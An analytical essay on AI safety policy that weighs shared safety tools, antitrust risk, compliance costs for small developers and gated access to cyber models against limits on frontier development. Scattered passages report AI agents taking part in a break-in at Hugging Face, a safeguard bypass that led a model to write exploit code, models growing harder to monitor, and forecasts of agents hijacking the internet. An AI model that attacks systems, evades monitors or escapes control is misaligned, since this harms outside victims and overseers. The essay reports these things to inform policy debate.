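Tool-sharing can itself restrict competition, as a dispute over smog showed half a century ago. By the early 1950s scientists had linked the smog in Los Angeles to car exhaust. The big American carmakers responded with a joint research programme, run through the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls royalty-free, so each company could use whatever the others invented.

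In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had used the programme to avoid competing on pollution control. According to the complaint, they had agreed in 1961 to hold back a device that reduced fumes from the engine's crankcase. They could have fitted it to 1962-model cars nationwide but waited until 1963. The government also alleged that in 1964 they had agreed to tell California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. California then approved devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

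The companies settled in the same year without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial. They promised not to conspire to delay pollution controls and had to let others use their existing patents free of charge.

The sharing agreement would have made delay attractive to carmakers. A company that invented a better device had to give it to its competitors, so it could not win customers by being first. It would still have to pay to fit the device if regulators learned that it worked and made it compulsory. Each company expected the others to wait, so none had much reason to hurry.

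In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about $1 billion in total. The two companies had worked with Daimler on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, and the three had then agreed not to clean it better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission found the agreement not to compete illegal, but it raised no objection to some of the joint technical work, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

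Members of the Alliance could face the same antitrust risk without discussing a slowdown, for example by agreeing that none would release a better monitor for agents until all of them could. Roger Alford, a former official of the antitrust division, told Clubic that a collective agreement to withhold safety measures could expose laboratories to charges of fixing quality. The Alliance can reduce this risk by stating in its rules that members may always release something safer than the shared version, and release it earlier.

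### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia earns most of its money from hardware used to train and run AI. A hospital that downloads a free model still needs a computer to run it on, often one with Nvidia's chips. Open models therefore increase the number of potential customers, as Bluewin observed when the Alliance launched. Open safety tools have a similar effect, since a hospital worried about the risks of an agent is more likely to run it if it can confine it cheaply.

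Limits on training could reduce Nvidia's sales. One of the limits Amodei suggested is on the computing power used to train a model, which is what Nvidia sells. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it profits from closed models too. Because it benefits when more computing is used, it has a strong commercial reason to prefer shared tools to a slowdown. That is a good reason not to rely on Nvidia's word that tools are enough, though it doesn't make the tools any worse.

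The Alliance combines its technical work with lobbying. At its launch, it asked regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", BBC News reported. It also warned that blanket restrictions would leave power with a few providers of closed models. The US government was reportedly considering restrictions on powerful Chinese models at the time. Such lobbying is legal, and Hugging Face's experience in July gives some support to the argument that open models help defenders. But a body that campaigns against restrictions on open models has an incentive to play down the dangers its own tools cannot address.

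Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give it more influence over where people find models. Of the $12.93 billion price, about $11.9 billion would go to investors and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. The deal had not closed by early December, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027.

Two people told Reuters that Justice Department officials have asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Hugging Face's website could list models tuned for Nvidia's chips first, and Nvidia might learn from download figures which competing chips were gaining ground. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the platform will stay open to other companies' hardware and never require Nvidia's, according to Asianet Newsable's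 *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest In $12.9 Billion Hugging Face*. The promise would be more reliable if it were a binding condition of the merger.

The questions form part of a longer investigation into Nvidia. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, officials have also explored whether the company unfairly offered more AI chips to customers that bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq. Reuters stressed that an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing and found no sign that President Trump was involved. Trump is close to the company, however. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Huang resigned in November during a scandal and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied it.

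### What the closed laboratories stand to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic charge for access to their models, and open-weight competitors are undercutting them. Mozilla estimated in September that leading open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A rule that burdened open models would help the closed laboratories keep their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic also have to reassure investors, since both filed confidentially during the summer to sell shares to the public.

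A voluntary pause reduces the lead of the companies that adopt it, while a compulsory one can protect that lead. If only the closed laboratories paused for three months and their open competitors kept the same pace, the gap between them would shrink from about four months to little more than one, whereas a pause that bound everyone would leave it at four months. Anthropic's own delay is some evidence that its concern about safety is sincere. Its support for a law is weaker evidence, because commercial interest would lead it to the same position.

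Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many of their fears are genuine but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". His warning is a stronger reason to change who writes the rules than to have no rules.

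Closed laboratories can also exclude competitors through shared tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing brings companies together to search important software for vulnerabilities, and its members got exclusive access to a powerful model, Mythos Preview. According to an April analysis cited by AI Central, the arrangement might violate Section 1. Keeping a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities away from criminals is a reasonable aim. It would justify vetting members, but not refusing a careful security company because it competes with one of them.

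### Who writes the default test

When people use a test by default, without considering alternatives, the company that wrote it benefits. Its engineers know the test before anyone else does, and the test's categories tend to match the risks they already work on. Small technical choices can matter just as much. If a test for agent sandboxes gave full marks only to systems with a monitor on a separate processor, Nvidia's servers could get full marks with Sentry, while a good sandbox on a competitor's ordinary server could not.

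In 1971 a manufacturer used a safety standards body against a competitor. An employee of McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the American market for a boiler safety device, was vice-chairman of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers committee that interpreted the boiler code. He helped to draft a question to the committee about a new competitor's design. The chairman's reply implied that the design was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The competitor, Hydrolevel, sued, and in 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable for what its volunteers had done.

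The Alliance and similar bodies could adopt several rules against this:

- People whose employer sells a competing product take no part in decisions about that product.
- The test describes the result a system must achieve, such as stopping an agent within a second, and leaves the method open.
- Before adopting a test, the body tries it on hardware and models from at least three unrelated companies.
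- A developer that fails can appeal to people who did not write the test.
- Rankings combine tests from several authors and publish each score separately.

Since 2004, American law has allowed a standards body to get protection against triple damages if it is open, balances the interests of its participants, follows a fair procedure, hears appeals and works by consensus. The companies that take part do not share this protection, so they still risk triple damages if they break competition law.

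Open membership does not by itself prevent one industry from capturing a standards body. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose code governs electrical wiring in much of the United States, was about to approve plastic pipes for carrying wires through buildings. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies in 1988, after eight years of litigation. Limiting the votes of any one industry would have stopped the steelmakers at a lower cost.

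## Costs and access for smaller developers

The steel companies spent more than $100,000 to fill a standards meeting with their supporters, while a firm of ten people may struggle to send one engineer to such a meeting. Shared safety tools can still save a small firm a great deal of work, because it can download code that larger companies have already written and tested. But it has few people to install the code, run the tests and keep up with changes.

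### A yearly budget for ten people

A ten-person start-up that sells insurers an agent for checking repair bills could confine the agent with OpenShell, write access rules in Cedar and test each new version with Model Risk Bench. All three are free to download. The firm could just use the tools, or it could also join platforms to influence them.

CoSAI's *Join Us* page lists annual dues of $6,300 for organisations with 10 to 99 employees and $2,600 for smaller ones, so the start-up's dues rise by $3,700 a year when it hires its tenth employee. The Alliance's website gives no price, so the budget below instead uses the fee for another Linux Foundation project, the Agentic AI Foundation, which supports open-source AI software. Its *Members* page lists an annual fee of $10,000 for companies with fewer than 100 employees, or $5,000 for those that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

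The staff costs assume that an engineer costs $800 a day and works 220 days a year.

| Item | Uses the tools only | Also joins both platforms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $0 | $0 | Free to download |
| Computing for tests | $9,000 | $9,000 | Assumption: 3,000 agent runs a month at $0.25 each |
| Installing and configuring | $16,000 | $16,000 | Assumption: 20 days |
| Updates and reading results | $19,200 | $19,200 | Assumption: two days a month |
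| Working groups | $0 | $9,600 | Assumption: one day a month |
| CoSAI dues | $0 | $6,300 | Published price |
| Alliance dues | $0 | $10,000 | Assumption: same as the Agentic AI Foundation's fee |
| **Total** | **$44,200** | **$70,100** | |

Staff time makes up about 80% of the cheaper budget, at 44 days, or a fifth of one engineer's year. The whole budget equals about 2.5% of the start-up's staff spending, if everyone costs as much as the engineer. A company of 1,000 people that did the same work for one similar product would spend 0.025%. Large companies usually have more products to protect, but they can reuse much of the set-up.

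The tools are probably still worth the money. If two of the start-up's engineers spent six months writing their own sandbox and tests, their time would cost $176,000, and their code would be far less tested than the shared code.

The computing estimate is the least certain. If each run cost $2.50, because the agent worked for longer or used a more expensive model, the bill would rise from $9,000 to $90,000. Even at $0.25 a run, the start-up could not afford strong evidence about rare failures, because showing a failure rate below one in a million would take three million runs without a failure and cost $750,000. The start-up can save money by reading published scores for the model it uses, but those scores do not cover its combination of model, instructions and tools.

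Anyone can do technical work in CoSAI or OpenSSF without paying for membership. If the start-up does pay to join CoSAI, it gets a seat on the governing board, where each organisation has one vote. The Agentic AI Foundation lists no board seat for its cheapest tier, but guarantees one to each of its eight top members, who pay $350,000 a year. Both bodies charge large companies more, but not in proportion to their size. The start-up would pay CoSAI $630 per employee, while an ordinary sponsor with more than 2,000 employees would pay less than $16 per employee.

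The start-up also faces a long queue to join the Alliance. It can use the tools and comment on drafts while it waits, so the delay matters little unless a customer wants to see it on the member list. If that held up a $120,000-a-year contract for three months, the start-up would lose $30,000 in revenue, more than all its membership fees.

### How voluntary tools become compulsory

Customers can make a voluntary tool hard to refuse. An insurer that buys AI agents might require every supplier to pass a certain test. Microsoft has already required some suppliers whose AI systems have sensitive uses to hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an otherwise voluntary international standard on how organisations manage AI. A certificate costs more than a free test because the supplier has to pay an outside auditor.

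Insurers can do the same by charging more or refusing cover. Around 2021, many began to require companies buying cyber insurance to protect their logins with a second step, such as a code from a phone. An early example for AI agents comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, which published a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 and offers insurance linked to audits against it. This condition is weaker than the one on logins because a developer can still buy insurance elsewhere.

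Regulators and legislators can cite a voluntary document in a binding rule, as Texas did in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. Under that law, a company that discovers a violation through its own review has a defence if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Companies can still ignore these frameworks, but they then lose this defence.

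The standards in these examples are older than Model Risk Bench, but its public ranking could help buyers adopt it quickly. Other groups are making standards easier to put into contracts. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation to turn general AI standards into criteria that an assessor can check. Buyers can check whether each agent has its own identity and a log, whereas a promise to "manage agents responsibly" is hard to enforce.

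John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that many new AI security initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments step in. If they succeed, later laws may well cite their standards, and a small firm could be bound by rules it had no time to comment on in draft.

### What websites did after the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how buyers can react when their suppliers become a legal risk. Websites use outside vendors, many of which handle personal data, to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. After regulators began enforcing the law in May 2018, a website could face legal penalties for sharing data with these vendors.

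In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining the most.

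By the end of 2018, both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole, but not in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. According to the 2022 working paper by Johnson and colleagues, use of advertising vendors fell 24% in the first week and was still down 6% at the end of the year. Concentration among these vendors rose about 25% and was still up 6% at the end of the year.

The recovery is less reassuring than it looks. Regulators fined nobody in this industry over these practices until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. Sites had also been using more vendors for over a decade, so it is hard to say how many they would have used without the law. The drop in the first week is better evidence of the law's effect, because little else could have caused it so suddenly.

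The GDPR's lesson for AI is mainly about purchasing. An insurer that is nervous about AI agents may choose a well-known supplier over a start-up, even if both use the same sandbox. The analogy is weaker in other respects. Under the GDPR, every extra vendor that handled personal data added to a website's risk, so cutting vendors was an easy way to comply. An insurer that wants an agent still needs a supplier. A respected shared test could even help a start-up, because a good score could reassure customers who don't know its name.

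The study also measured which vendors websites chose, not what firms spent on compliance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews several studies of the GDPR, cites a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and a rise of 0.1% to 0.6% in production costs. It describes these effects as modest but reports that smaller firms bore more of the burden.

*It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021) reports interviews with businesses three years after the GDPR took effect. One small firm said its only cost was a "minimal" fee to the British regulator. Another thought it was paying more because it had moved to cloud providers that complied with the law, but it could not say how much more. Small firms may therefore pay part of the cost of compliance through their suppliers' prices without noticing.

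### Limits that exempt small developers

A law that applies to every AI product can be expensive for a small firm. *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023) cites an official assessment of the EU's AI Act, which put the yearly cost of compliance at €29,277 for a product that cost €170,000 to develop, or about 17% of the development cost. The paper argues that the real figure is higher. Voluntary tools are not necessarily cheap either, since the official estimate is not far below the start-up's budget for using them.

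Limits on frontier development can avoid this cost by applying only above a threshold. California's 2025 frontier AI law imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under a similar threshold, Amodei's proposed waiting period would create no paperwork for the start-up, because it does not train frontier models. The start-up would have to wait longer for better models to build on, but so would its competitors. A well-drafted limit could therefore be cheaper for the smallest firms than a shared platform that customers expect them to use.

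Drafting such a rule is hard. A revenue threshold would not cover a small laboratory that trained a very capable model with investors' money, while a threshold based on computing power could cover a university that did the same. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat a ten-person firm that retrains an open-weight frontier model. India's data protection law lets the government choose which companies carry the heaviest duties. This is flexible, but the 2026 review warns that the government might not reserve those duties for the largest companies.

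A threshold that exempts small developers also does not protect those that depend on a larger company's product. If a law stopped large developers from releasing open-weight models, a start-up that builds on such models would be exempt but would still lose access to new ones. It might then have to pay for a closed model or keep using an old open one.

### Who can use the strongest cyber models

Small firms also need to defend themselves against cyberattacks, but the most capable models for this work are not open to everyone. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved applicants two levels of access, Blue and Red, at which its models refuse fewer cybersecurity requests. Blue is for everyday defence, such as examining malicious code and checking that a fix works, while Red is for advanced work, such as proving that an attacker could exploit a weakness.

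| | Open-weight model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with suitable hardware | Approved individuals and organisations | Approved organisations |
| Refusals on cyber requests | The user can change them | Fewer on some models | Fewer on more models, including the newest |
| Specialised cyber models | Any that developers have released | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |
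| Can the provider end access? | No, once the user has the file | Yes | Yes |

Blue allows far fewer advanced requests than Red. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reported an internal OpenAI test of such requests, including how to bypass a login or combine several weaknesses into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red, completed 95% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% with Blue and 1.5% with its normal safeguards. OpenAI built the test from requests that Blue is largely meant to refuse, so the low score does not mean Blue is useless. However, defenders without Red have to do these tasks by other means.

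Suppose a scan finds 400 possible weaknesses in the start-up's code, and its engineers can repair 20 a month. They could use Red to find out which ones an attacker can exploit and repair those first. Otherwise, they have to guess, hire a specialist or spend 20 months working through the list.

OpenAI has a good reason to be selective about access, since the abilities that help defenders also help attackers. It says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 weaknesses in the core of one operating system that could give an intruder extra powers. If everyone got the model on the same day, criminals could exploit such weaknesses before anyone fixed them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says defenders should have broad access, but that it should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

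Large organisations can prove more easily that they are trustworthy. One of OpenAI's criteria is whether an applicant can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which a security company with thousands of customers can show more easily than an honest firm of ten people. The Emirati news agency WAM (2026) reported that NATO gained access in November. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Blue alone does not reduce refusals on the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

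The start-up could apply for Red as a business, but no contract or purchase guarantees approval. If approved, it could use the model to test its own agent but could not build the model into the product it sells. Doing that requires a separate partnership with OpenAI. Business Standard names Accenture, IBM and Cisco among the partners. Other companies can buy the partners' products, which spreads the benefits but makes small firms customers of the large ones.

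OpenAI has tried to reach organisations that have less money. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants to spend within about six months of September. Those with priority include water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks, non-profits and people who maintain open-source software. By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had Daybreak.

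The subsidy is substantial, but applicants can't rely on it when planning. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, guarantees neither funding nor a decision date. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* noted that OpenAI had not published detailed criteria for independent open-source projects. Organisations that receive credits may have to pay for the service themselves, or stop using it, from around March 2027.

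Developers can use an open-weight model without anyone's approval, as Hugging Face found in July when it turned to GLM 5.2. But the hardware can be a barrier. Even at one byte per parameter, GLM 5.2's 744 billion parameters would need 744 gigabytes of memory, about 23 times what a 32-gigabyte laptop has. A start-up could rent a server instead. At an assumed $30 an hour, a 40-hour investigation would cost $1,200, which is affordable, but someone would need to have learned to run the model before the emergency.

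In IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, Nvidia's Justin Boitano said the Alliance wants to "democratize access to agentic defense". Alliance members Nvidia, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation also belong to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, so they can use open or closed models, whichever suits the job. A small firm outside these programmes is limited to open models and the public versions of closed ones.

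### Ways to widen access

Several organisations have already adopted measures that help smaller developers, though most of them leave a gap.

| Measure | Who has adopted it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work open to non-members | CoSAI, OpenSSF | Pay for the time it takes |
| Lower fees for small organisations | CoSAI, Agentic AI Foundation | Small firms still pay more per employee |
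| One vote per organisation | CoSAI | Firms that cannot afford the dues |
| Free membership | Agentic AI Foundation, for approved non-profits, universities and governments | Small companies; free members have no vote |
| Credits for using models | OpenAI | Certainty about who gets them and for how long |
| Computing power for shared projects | AI Alliance | Work outside its core projects |
| Code that works with different models and hardware | GitLab, OpenShell | Related tools that need one maker's hardware, such as Sentry |

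The AI Alliance (*A vibrant, competitive, open AI industry*), which is separate from the Open Secure AI Alliance despite the similar name, has a membership tier for start-ups, but only more expensive tiers include a vote on its policy committee. GitLab (2026), which makes software for developers and joined the Open Secure AI Alliance in October, argues that customers should be able to choose among models and cloud providers. This choice matters most to small firms, which can rarely afford to rebuild a product when a supplier raises its prices.

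Reserved votes would do more for smaller developers than low fees. A platform could, for example, keep two of its nine board seats for companies with fewer than 50 employees and let those companies elect directors to fill them. Neither CoSAI nor the Agentic AI Foundation lists such seats among its membership benefits. Small firms would still need time to attend meetings, so the platform might also have to pay their representatives.

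For most small firms, simpler tools would be worth more than cheaper membership. Waiving CoSAI's dues would save the start-up $6,300 a year. Safe default settings and ready-made policies that halved the time for installation and updates would save it $17,600 in the first year, whether or not it joined any group. Written guidance can also save time. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenSSF published guides to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members, Added AI Security Resources*. A similar guide for OpenShell could include a tested policy for a common task, such as reading a customer's file and sending a summary, so that a firm of ten would only have to change the names.

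## Whether shared tools can replace limits on development

A tested policy that a small firm can copy lowers the cost of safety, which benefits frontier developers too. If the tools became good enough, limits on development might be unnecessary. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, comes close to arguing this. According to Business Today, he said the industry needs no new laws because market forces already push companies towards safe products. He also said that a company should not release a product it isn't confident in, and that if development seems uncontrollable, the company should pause, fix the problem and continue.

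Huang still speaks for Nvidia after briefly resigning in November, though Khaleej Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, President 'effective immediately'* (2026) reported that a committee of independent directors was still investigating him.

Huang's remarks on speed hardened during the autumn, as Dina (2026) observed in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Weeks after advising companies to pace their work if they felt out of control, he told CBS News that the industry should go as fast as it can, whatever anyone else does. He also put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. His two pieces of advice are compatible if a company can always tell when it is losing control. OpenAI could not tell in July, when it learned of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had gone public.

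### The case for tools

Huang, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Alliance argue between them that safety is a matter of engineering, that companies profit from it, and that openness exposes faults sooner. Their conclusion also depends on safety work keeping up with increasingly capable models, an assumption they seldom state.

The engineering claim has considerable support. Cedar's proofs and tests found real bugs, and Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Even Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and the complaint also applies to Huang.

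Engineers can fix only the problems they can observe. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. A defender of tools can answer that this calls for better monitors, such as the one Goodfire is developing. But if a model is too capable for today's monitors, someone has to decide whether to wait for better ones, which a tool cannot do.

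Zuckerberg argues that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" because customers will choose models they trust. Amodei has seen a similar effect in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Customers mainly reward the safety they can see. An insurer will drop an agent that writes false summaries, so its supplier has every reason to prevent them. But the July attack harmed Hugging Face, which was not the customer for the agents' work. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test, so Huang's rule against releasing unsafe products would not have stopped them. Chemical companies similarly did better at preventing accidents in their own plants than at cutting pollution.

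There is some evidence of how caution affects AI companies' competitive position and share prices. OpenAI says its September pause in training came at "a real competitive cost". Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* found a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its latest delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the delay.

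Courts could correct the incentive by making developers pay for harm to outsiders. Amodei wants to keep that liability, and says that complying with a new safety law should not protect a company from it. He does not think liability is enough on its own. A lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

The claim about openness is strongest for tools and tests. Anyone can read Cedar's code, and a developer who finds a fault can fix it for everyone. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu AI, extends the argument to models, saying security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, according to TechCentral.

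A case from June 2026 complicates his argument. Within days of Anthropic launching its closed models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon researchers bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote exploit code. The US government placed both models under export controls, and Anthropic had to disable them worldwide overnight.

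Outsiders can also find faults quickly in a closed model if they have access to it. The main difference is that nobody can switch off a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Supporters of open models could reply that the shutdown itself was the harm. Users lost both models for about two weeks over a flaw that Anthropic considered minor, since it had shown that less capable competing models could do the same. That is a stronger reason for setting clear rules on when to withdraw a model than for making withdrawal impossible.

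The hardest question to settle is whether safety work can keep up with AI development. Amodei says AI has been advancing much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. METR published findings in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. AI also speeds up safety work. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Claude is helping Anthropic write secure replacements for software it now gets from other companies.

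Even if safety work and capabilities work both doubled in speed, shared tools might not be enough to replace limits on development, because people would still have to read test results, investigate alarms and decide what to do, and they can't do this twice as fast. The case for relying on tools alone would be much stronger if someone could show that safety work was speeding up more than capabilities work.

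### The case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) explained why he had changed his mind about a slowdown. He thinks it would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not have made much use of the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can do these things, so researchers can study them to learn how to prevent worse behaviour.

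He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His main example is the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within six to 12 months, agents with similar motives and greater skill could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one well-informed person's forecast, with no published calculation behind it. If the figures are wrong, the argument for using the time well still holds, but the work may be more or less urgent than he suggests.

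His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Altman agreed and stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. According to the Los Angeles Times, he wrote on social media that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and safety cases have significant costs. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use. If a company requires one before each step in development, its safety tools already slow it down.

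On 30 November both men went further. Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

- Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could block training, internal use or release.
- Evaluators would work inside each company.
- A waiting period would limit the use of new models to improve their successors.
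- Further measures would control the overall pace of the frontier.

Anthropic also acted alone, delaying its next model's pre-training, originally due in November, by at least six weeks. The delay will be longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. The delay is short, but Mathur reports Amodei's point that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

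Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use the model at once for safety and security work. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

A fixed wait slows development more when development is already fast. If a company needs 120 days to build a better model with the help of the last one, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12%, and a 60-day wait by at most 50%. The real effect would be smaller, because the company can keep using its older model during the wait. But if AI reduced the 120 days to 30 and the company needed its newest model for the work, a 60-day wait would triple the cycle to 90 days. So a wait that has little effect in ordinary times would slow development a great deal if AI began rapidly improving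 itself, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it.

Altman and Brockman proposed two principles in their statement. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, though these limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor the model. Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

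Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that OpenAI's statement does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The statement relies on standards shared by the laboratories, while Amodei wants a law because he does not trust self-regulation alone.

A supporter of shared tools might accept a conditional limit. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that consumers could not easily get that guidance. People can agree to such a promise while disagreeing about whether the danger is near, because someone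 who expects the model never to reach X should also expect the promise never to require safeguards or a delay.

Huang himself advises pausing development if it seems uncontrollable, until the problem is fixed. He and Amodei therefore disagree more about who decides that there is an emergency than about whether to stop in one. Huang leaves that decision to the company, while Amodei would let a regulator overrule a company that is confident but wrong.

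### How safer tools can buy more speed

When a tool makes AI development safer, companies can respond by developing AI faster, much as a driver with better brakes may take a bend faster. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first transformative AI.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a competitor's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster.

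Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, one of which leads by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worth doing if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), the value to the follower of letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be no safer than

*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1, without tempting the follower to overtake. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Halving the enmity raises its safety to 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster to 20%.

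The original model doesn't include shared tools, but they are easy to add. If a tool gives every team *k* times as much safety for the same loss of speed, the leader can reach a safety level of *k*Δ/*e*. Doubling *k* would then cut the 60% risk to 20%, as much as halving the enmity would. But if the two teams are level, Δ is zero, and so is the leader's safety, however good the tools are. A rule requiring both teams to choose a safety level of at least 0.9 would keep the risk at or below 10% even then, provided that both obeyed it.

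Real competition is less brutal than the model assumes, because several AI companies can prosper at once and none knows exactly how much risk it is taking. The model is still useful for identifying when tools are least likely to help, which is when competitors are close together and each thinks coming second would be a disaster.

Armstrong and his colleagues also found that risk can rise when teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to cut corners. The progress figures OpenAI decided to publish are useful for enforcing an agreement, but without one they may intensify the race. Reports on failed safeguards are less likely to do so, as long as they don't reveal how capable an unreleased model is.

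Robert Trager and colleagues at GovAI published a model in 2022 in which developers also choose how much performance to pursue. In its basic form, safety is

*A* × *X*^α / *p*^θ,

where *X* is the effort a developer puts into safety, *A* is the quality of its safety methods and *p* is the performance of its system. The exponent α sets how much extra effort helps, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1 and effort stays the same, a tool that doubles *A* lets a developer double performance with no loss of safety. A developer that uses the tool to triple performance ends up a third less safe than it was before. Better safety methods can therefore increase the danger, though only if developers respond strongly enough.

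Research on cars suggests that riskier behaviour often cancels out only part of the benefit of safety equipment. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the whole benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Later studies have mostly found a smaller effect. Drivers are an imperfect comparison, however, because they can be hurt in their own crashes, while much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people other than its developer. AI companies also take on some of the added risk deliberately, since they buy sandboxes partly so that they can give agents more access and leave them unattended for longer.

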